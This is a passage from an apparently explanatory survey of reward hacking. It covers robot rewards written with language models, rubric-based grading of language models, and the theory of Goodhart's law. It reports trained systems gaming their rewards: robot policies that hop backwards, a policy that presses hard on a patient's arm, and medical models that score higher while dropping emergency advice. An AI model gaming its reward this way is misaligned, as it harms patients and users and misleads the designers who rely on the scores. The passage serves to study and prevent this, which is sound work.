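The researchers also built two recipes from simple parts. They started from RDA and tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model describes its design before writing the code, and the system picks the policy from the peak of its own reward. The judge scores on a continuous scale and sees readings from the simulator as well as images. The system also keeps the current best reward until another beats it. ERA-S is the same except that it ranks policies by the reference reward instead of the judge's rating.

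ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development. ERA-U did strikingly well given that its search used no benchmark score. But the researchers compared the 24 variations by their benchmark success, so they chose the recipe partly using F.

### What people saw in the recordings

To check how well the benchmark scores reflected what the robots did, two of the researchers rated 257 recordings of trained policies. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the clips rank in the same order on both.

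| Tasks | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters scored more generously than the benchmark because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away for them to see whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark may well have been more accurate there. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark. The reference reward gives credit for an upright posture and forward speed, and the robots got that credit with movements that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling.

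The unnatural high scorers mentioned earlier were the nine HumanoidBench policies, out of 67, that earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward. The fault lies in the reference reward, which serves as F here, rather than in the learning algorithm. The researchers showed this by writing two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies.

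Unnatural movement isn't always a failure. A designer may not care how a robot walks, and the two raters agreed much less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). Ratings from two people who helped write the paper are also weak evidence of what humans want. But the raters hardly disagreed on HumanoidBench, where they gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings. Few people would accept hopping backwards when they had asked a robot to walk.

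In Assistax, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on a separate reward meant to reflect human preferences.

Replacing F with a model that watches videos doesn't clearly solve the problem. On poor policies, the judge, Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters were. On high-scoring policies, it differed from the benchmark by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark, which overrates some policies. But a search without F depends on the judge most when choosing between good candidates. The judge had also scored clips in which the camera hid the outcome, until a person noticed and the researchers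 made new recordings.

F can stand in for an instruction fairly well when the instruction names a result that a simulator can test, such as a pressed button. It does worse when the instruction describes a way of moving, or when part of the goal is too obvious to mention, such as not hurting the patient. A better search can't make up for this, as with the car on the hard shoulder. Adding the missing requirement to F may not be enough either. Assistax's reference reward already includes terms for contact force, but it is a sum over 1,000 steps, so the total can still be good when one step is violent. A separate limit on peak force would have caught that step.

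## Turning a request into a grade for a language model

A simulator can measure whether a robot has pressed a button. A language model given a request such as "answer this medical question well" produces only text, so a *grader* has to turn that text into a number. The grader may be a model trained on people's preferences, a check of the final answer, a suite of software tests, or another language model that applies a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria in plain language.

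Most of the systems described here learn from the number through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The language model in training writes several answers to the same request. The grader scores each answer, and the algorithm works out its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training favours the last answer and discourages the first. If the grader mistakenly gave the first answer 0.6, the average would rise to 0.5, and training would favour the worst answer and discourage the two middling ones, even though their scores were correct.

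### Preferences, final answers and tests

In the older approach, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The model can learn qualities that people recognise but would struggle to write down. However, it returns only a score, without the reasons for people's preferences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models need many comparisons and tend to learn superficial cues such as length and formatting. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with pioneering the use of written principles to guide feedback, though it applied the same principles to every request.

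If a question has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This score measures whether the result is right, but it leaves out the reasoning, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, along with the explanation and anything else the person wanted. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how a model can answer a question about an image correctly through a shortcut that the image doesn't support. A medical answer can also name the right drug but explain it in a dangerous way.

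For a request like "fix this bug", the grader can run the repaired program against a suite of tests. The tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check. Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February in leap years, and the only test for this uses 29 February 2024. A patch that accepts only that date would pass, and so would a correct repair written so badly that nobody could maintain it. Gunjal and colleagues treat both kinds of check as a rubric with a single criterion, which a program evaluates.

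### From criteria to a reward

A request such as "answer this medical question well" has many parts, and no program can check most of them. Gunjal and colleagues gave each question its own rubric and computed the reward as a weighted share of the criteria met:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria, using a reference answer for each question. The models also labelled each criterion, and the researchers turned the labels into weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall. A pitfall criterion describes a mistake, and an answer earns the weight by avoiding it.

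Another model, the *judge*, grades the answer on each criterion. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a toolkit that sends each criterion to the judge separately, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next, and allows a verdict of "can't tell". Some systems allow half marks. Others give mistakes negative weights and then clip the total to between 0 and 1.

The judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this *implicit* aggregation, and the weighted sum *explicit*. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31 per cent higher than a model trained on marks given without a rubric. A separate comparison, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept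 out of training, shows how much the source of the criteria matters:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric and a reference answer each added about 8 points, and together they added 12. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, so training that exploited its grading errors could also have inflated the test scores. But accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, also rose by up to 7 per cent over the model trained without a rubric. Lenient grading can't easily explain that gain.

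### An empty answer that wins

Suppose a user writes, "My father's mouth is drooping on one side and his speech is slurred. What should I do?" One answer is "Call an ambulance now. This could be a stroke." Another expresses sympathy, lists conditions that can cause these symptoms and explains why his medical history matters, but never tells the user to get help.

| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer | Well-phrased answer |
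|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains that several conditions can cause these symptoms | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Explains why his medical history matters | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Is sympathetic in tone | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.0 ÷ 2.7 = 0.37 | 1.7 ÷ 2.7 = 0.63 |

The judge has made no mistake. In a group of these two answers, the terse one has an advantage of −1 and the other +1, so training moves the model towards the answer that could lead to the father's death. A weight above 1.7 on the first criterion would fix this case, but in a longer rubric the vital criterion would have to outweigh all the other points a bad answer could earn.

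*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same thing in real training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward, and measured two scores on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria, the kind that training rewards. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply that met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

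The answers had become four times as long, but shortening them by 42 per cent did not change their appropriateness. A test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases helps to explain why. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9, so a model that dropped this advice and named a medical item would still earn a higher reward.

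The damage depends on the kind of request. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in about 66 per cent of pairs and the other in about 94 per cent. Both preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, and they disagreed in science.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal even with a strong judge. A panel of three leading models compared a model's answers before and after medical training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

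Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the criteria. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something. People who can list the facts an answer should include still can't list every way it might mislead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but required answers to meet groups of them together, they recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge mark the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent, which fits the success of implicit aggregation in the 2025 work. Most of the loss remained both times, so the two explanations are compatible.

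Format is another easy way to gain marks. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 requests with detailed instructions, each with about seven expert-curated criteria, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as judge. On 81 other requests, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some content and factual criteria remained unmet. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because people who ask for a particular format do want it, and the researchers sorted the criteria into types by keyword from a small sample. The gain is also uncertain, because they had picked the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 requests. When GPT-5.4-mini graded fresh answers, the score rose from 0.772 to 0.795, which could be chance.

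### Vetoes and inferred weights

A *veto* prevents an answer from making up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as the phases of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A model writes the groups and clauses once, before training.

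With ProRubric, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 for appropriateness instead of 26.0, and 35.0 for coverage instead of 32.1. The larger Qwen3-8B's appropriateness rose from 29.5 to 45.8. Recommending a needless test now lowered the score by 5.8 points. The smaller model's appropriateness was still well below the untrained version's 54.1, which the researchers attribute partly to the untrained model's conservative answers.

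The groups' scores are still added together, so an answer can make up for a failed group with points from the others. If the ambulance criterion had a group to itself, the well-phrased answer would still score higher, by 0.63 to 0.37. If all four criteria formed one group, both answers would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which sets the whole reward to 0 if an answer fails any essential criterion. The terse answer would keep its 0.37 and the well-phrased one would get 0. Tian and colleagues apply a veto to pitfalls, so a confirmed mistake cancels the credit for both the rubric and a correct final answer.

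A weighted sum also hides differences between answers. An answer to the man with the sick father that only lists possible causes in a sympathetic tone earns 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 point, exactly as much as "Call an ambulance now." Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address such ties with a method from exam design. Their Rubric Response Theory assumes that each answer has an overall quality z, and that the probability of its meeting criterion j is

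P(answer meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the request and the criterion, and adjusts its predictions to fit new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the verdicts together, starting from the assumption that most answers have a z near 0.

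Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that meets only the easiest criterion gets a reward of about −0.34, and one that meets only the hardest gets about −0.25. A plain count would give both answers one out of three.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as judge. With their method, the model met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than with the weighted sum. On medical and science criteria that the original model often missed, the gain was at least 2.8 points. The method can also select the most informative criteria to judge, and with half the criteria it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all of them. But it made almost no difference to two other models, Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each result comes from one training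 run. In tests with artificial errors, a plain count of the criteria worked better when the judge was too lenient towards long answers.

The inferred weights also reflect how much a verdict reveals about quality rather than the importance of the criterion. If good and bad answers were equally likely to fail to mention the ambulance, the method would give that criterion little weight.

### Credit for missing content

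Vetoes depend on correct verdicts, and judges often give credit for things that an answer doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation, and whether this varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

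To see how common this is, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer, one without any of the content that met the criterion and one without the general remarks. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General remarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
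| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the remaining credit may be due to GPT-5.5 failing to delete every trace of the required content. Even so, removing the content GPT-4o-mini was supposed to check for changed its verdict only 11 percentage points more often than removing filler.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness by checking a training judge's verdicts against their panel's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and looked at criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, all three panel members rejected 39 per cent of these new credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Across all runs, 36 per cent of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. In another 35 per cent, the judge inferred something that the answer didn't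 say, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or merely the right topic.

Judges can also fail to notice that an answer is too long. In a test on 100 invented chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash recognised only 2 of 14 such answers. To study weaknesses like this one at a time, researchers can plant a known bias in a judge and observe how training exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment for this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

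Fan and Yoon's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

*Satisfaction* is whether the answer meets the criterion, *coverage* is whether the required content is there, and *support* is whether the evidence backs it. An answer that states the wrong sample size for a study covers the point but doesn't meet the criterion. Most of the tasks also have a second check without the judge, in which a small model reads only the answer and tries to solve multiple-choice questions about facts the answer should contain.

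On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 76.8 per cent with the full method and 70.0 per cent with ordinary GRPO. But a different training algorithm, DAPO, reached 76.6 per cent without the new checks. Removing only the evidence checks gives a better idea of their value. Without them, the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 1.22 points on a hard version of HealthBench, and a version that can read images lost 2.59 on a test with dental X-rays. Each configuration had a single run, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

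A program can check some criteria without a judge's opinion. Yu and colleagues work with questions about images, where an answer may have to include a particular number, time or position. A language model copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it can't copy the correct value or work out the answer itself. A judge handles only the criteria that no program can check.

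Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three collections of questions and compared the results with training on final answers alone. The average score over 15 benchmarks rose for each collection, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. These gains come from the whole system, including the veto on essential criteria. In separate audits, the program checks and the hidden information reduced false credit for failed answers.

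### Criteria that change during training

A rubric fixed before training can't cover tricks that the model hasn't yet discovered. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model add criteria throughout training. Their system, built on Qwen3-8B, searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 read several reports on the same question, along with the sources the system had found, and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful findings that the rubric had missed, and others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The training procedure dropped any new criterion on which all the reports scored the same and kept those on which scores varied most.

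Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Changing the rubrics during training accounts for only a small part of this gain, since training with only the initial rubrics gave a score at most 2 points lower, though the gap widened as training went on. Access to sources when writing the rubrics also seems to help. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with rubrics written after a web search, 55.6 with rubrics written from the model's memory, and 54.8 with one general rubric for every question.

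*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts. It also describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies during training.

Fan and Yoon revise the wording of existing criteria instead of adding new ones. For the stent patient, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so a remark about regional differences would no longer be enough. To stop the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does, they accept a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings the judge's grades closer to those of a panel of stronger models. By the end of training, the system had revised 45.2 per cent of the HealthBench criteria. It also gave more weight to the types of criteria that the model failed most often.

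Qwen3-4B lost 3.17 points on the hard version of HealthBench when the rubric's wording and weights were both frozen. Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of the model on the finished rubric from the start, but its score rose only from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 13.02 for the copy whose rubric changed during training. They suggest that the criteria worked because they matched the errors the model was making at the time.

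## When a higher reward can mean a worse outcome

A language model trained on a medical rubric can earn more reward while its advice gets worse. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. People now use the law more broadly to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

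Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest score also tends to pick a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so a rule that links readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms.
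- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that informative answers might tend to be both longer and better. A model that merely learns to write longer answers then gains reward without improving.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims exploits the proxy. In colonial India, the story goes, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

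CoastRunners looks like an extremal failure. Among people trying to win, a higher score probably went with a better race, but circling in the lagoon was far from anything they normally did.

Regressional error is unavoidable, since no practical proxy is exact, but it can be mild. Suppose that the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. Both scores overstate the value, but the higher-scoring candidate is still the better choice. That may no longer hold if the error is usually small but occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower value. A designer who tested the proxy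 on ordinary candidates might not notice this, because huge errors are rare.

### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule out such failures altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards put some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

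Here J is a policy's expected return. Switching from π to π′ would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*. A pair that ties under either reward doesn't count.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true values are [1, 1, 1]. If the owner rewards only the attic, [1, 0, 0], the robot earns 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning just the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The true values and the rewards are therefore a hackable pair, because the robot can earn a higher reward while leaving the owner worse off.

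If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, [1, 1, 0], the proxy is safe as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. To get a higher reward, it has to clean more of the rewarded rooms, and at worst it stops cleaning the kitchen, which is worth no more than the room it gains. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also choose at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, its proxy reward and true value both average 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, its proxy reward is 0 and its true value is 1, so the proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher.

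Ignoring differences in value is also risky. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room cleaned is safe for a robot that makes fixed choices. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general result about *stochastic* policies, which may choose their actions at random. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same return. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, they rank all those policies identically. Doubling the true reward or adding a potential-based bonus is safe because it keeps the ranking, but leaving out something that affects the ranking is unsafe.

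The proof relies on the fact that the return is linear in the visit counts, since it is the sum of each visit count times its reward. One can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward as an arrow in the direction in which the return rises fastest. Because policies can randomise, a point in the middle of this space can move slightly in any direction. Let p and t be the arrows for the proxy and the true reward, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. A small move in the direction p − t changes the two returns in proportion to:

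proxy: p · (p − t) = 1 − cos θ

true reward: t · (p − t) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, cos θ is below 1, so the proxy rises while the true reward falls. The robot with the proxy [1, 1, 0] can cause this by cleaning the attic slightly more often and cutting back on the kitchen by twice as much. The rewards can be unhackable only if the arrows point the same way, in which case they rank every policy identically. A trivial reward has no arrow, because no move changes its return.

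The theorem still applies if we consider only the good policies that a competent learner would end up with, because the argument needs only one policy and its close neighbours. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and for policies that choose actions almost without randomness.

The designer has more freedom when the set of policies is finite. They can turn the true reward's arrow gradually until two policies with different returns become tied, stopping before any ranking reverses. The new reward is then unhackable, even though it doesn't rank the policies identically to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy exists for any finite set with at least two policies whose visit counts differ. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight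 line. If they do, a reward that distinguishes the policies at all can only increase in one direction along the line, so it ranks them either exactly as the true reward does or exactly in reverse. This excludes every set of just two policies, because two points always lie on a line.

The reward [1, 1, 0] could be safe for deterministic policies, which never randomise, because these environments have only finitely many of them. However, there may be little room to simplify a reward this way. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that a simplified reward could give equal value to only one pair of the four deterministic policies without becoming trivial.

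*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that plan or train in a simulated world. Even with the right reward, an imperfect simulator will generally rank some policies in the wrong order if the set of policies is large enough. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies is not guaranteed to prevent these errors here, because returns are not linear in the simulator's probabilities.

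### Goals missing from the reward

The hackability theorem does not establish how much the owner could lose. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses this for rewards that omit part of the goal. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but limited resources eventually force the robot to reduce one to increase another. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the robot keeps increasing its reward towards the highest possible value.

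If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the reward leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to earn more reward.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and adds up the four. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of the four numbers may total at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

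| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the site gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue, and the designer benefits. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by only 0.14 while the true value falls by 1.86.

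Optimising an incomplete reward isn't always harmful. If all four attributes had started at 1, the true value would have risen from 4 to 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify a condition that guarantees a loss. The condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. When this is true, optimisation will eventually reduce the true value to any given level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever attributes the reward mentions and whatever method the robot uses.

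Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to meet the condition. Returns diminish when each further gain in revenue is worth less relative to the resources it uses. If the site could always trade one point of well-being for one point of revenue, a designer who simply adds the two would lose nothing, however far the trade went.

Diminishing returns are common, so the condition is plausible. The assumption that all attributes compete for the same resources is more questionable. A robot that clears a floor to make a room look tidy also removes things people could trip over, even if its reward doesn't include safety. The theorem also describes what happens if optimisation continues indefinitely, but a real system may stop well before the losses begin.

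Two remedies follow from the model. The first is to have the robot leave all unmentioned attributes unchanged. It then can't damage them, so any gain in reward is a real gain. But the site in the table has no spare attention at the start, so it couldn't improve at all with diversity and well-being fixed at 7. The second is to update the reward as conditions change, always including the attributes for which extra resources would do the most good. In the example, the designer would reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. The person must still know how much each attribute currently matters, including those, like community well-being, that are hard to measure.

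### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The website's true value improved before it declined. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why this can happen in reinforcement learning generally. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides, with deterministic policies at its corners. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this shape, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, until it reaches a side and has to turn.

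Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between cleaning the attic, cleaning the kitchen and standing idle. The proxy reward is 2 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, but the owner values the attic at 1 and the kitchen at 2. Standing idle is worth 0 under both.

| Stage | Attic | Kitchen | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| No idle time left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
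| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the robot can raise the proxy fastest by replacing idle time with work in the attic, which also benefits the owner. When it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy only by taking time from the kitchen, and the true reward then falls below where it started.

If the policy starts inside the shape and the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true reward always rises at first. A designer who tests early can therefore be reassured about a proxy that will later fail. Once the path reaches a side, the true reward can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. In the example, these angles are 60 and 30 degrees. As the path meets more sides during training, the second angle shrinks, which makes a fall more likely.

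Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens by optimising proxies in simulated grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Random rewards may behave differently from those that people write.

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and must stop when

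gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

Distance here means the change in visit counts. In the cleaning example, the proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance before the robot runs out of idle time and 0.71 afterwards. With θ at 60 degrees the threshold is 1.22, so training stops at the best point on the path. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost 10 to 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to stop training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

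### Errors that training never exploits

A hackable pair shows that a reversal is possible, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues accept this objection. A dishwashing robot could in theory neglect the dishes and solve climate change, and its reward would rank that below clean plates. The pair is hackable, but nobody need worry that training will miss such behaviour. (A less strict definition asks whether the proxy and the true reward are correlated under a base policy.)

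Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at which mistakes in a reward actually affect the training of a language model. They study policy gradient methods in a simplified setting, with one request, a finite list of possible answers and no sampling noise. If the answers have nothing in common that would make learning about one affect another, the score behind an answer's probability changes at the rate

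probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

A mistaken reward usually does no harm if it is still below the average reward, because training then makes the answer less likely. The exception is a mistake about the best answer, which the model needs to learn. An error also has little effect if the model rarely gives the answer it applies to, but this protection weakens as training continues. In the proof by Shang and colleagues, the initial probability below which the error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

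Some errors in the reward even help training. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the model initially gives them 1, 30 and 69 per cent of the time. The average reward is −0.44. Multiplying each answer's frequency by the amount its reward exceeds this average gives a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as high. The mediocre answer can crowd out the excellent one and leave training stuck for a long time. If the reward mistakenly gave the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer would be above average, and training would move directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

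The mistaken reward and the true reward are still a hackable pair. A model that gives the excellent answer 10 per cent of the time and bad answers otherwise gets −0.8 on average under both rewards. One that always gives the mediocre answer gets −1 under the mistaken reward and 0.8 under the true one. The mistaken reward therefore ranks the worse model higher, yet training on it reaches the excellent answer sooner than training on the true reward.

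Shang and colleagues tested this on real models by adding two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with either half a point for each requirement met or one point for meeting both and nothing otherwise. If one requirement was much easier for the model at the start, it could learn only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. If the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a large difference in difficulty is a warning sign but doesn't reliably predict which reward will work.

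This makes it hard to judge a reward by how often it ranks answers correctly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. Ignoring ranking errors that were unlikely to affect training usually better predicted which reward model would produce the most improvement, but the correlation remained below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

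### When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

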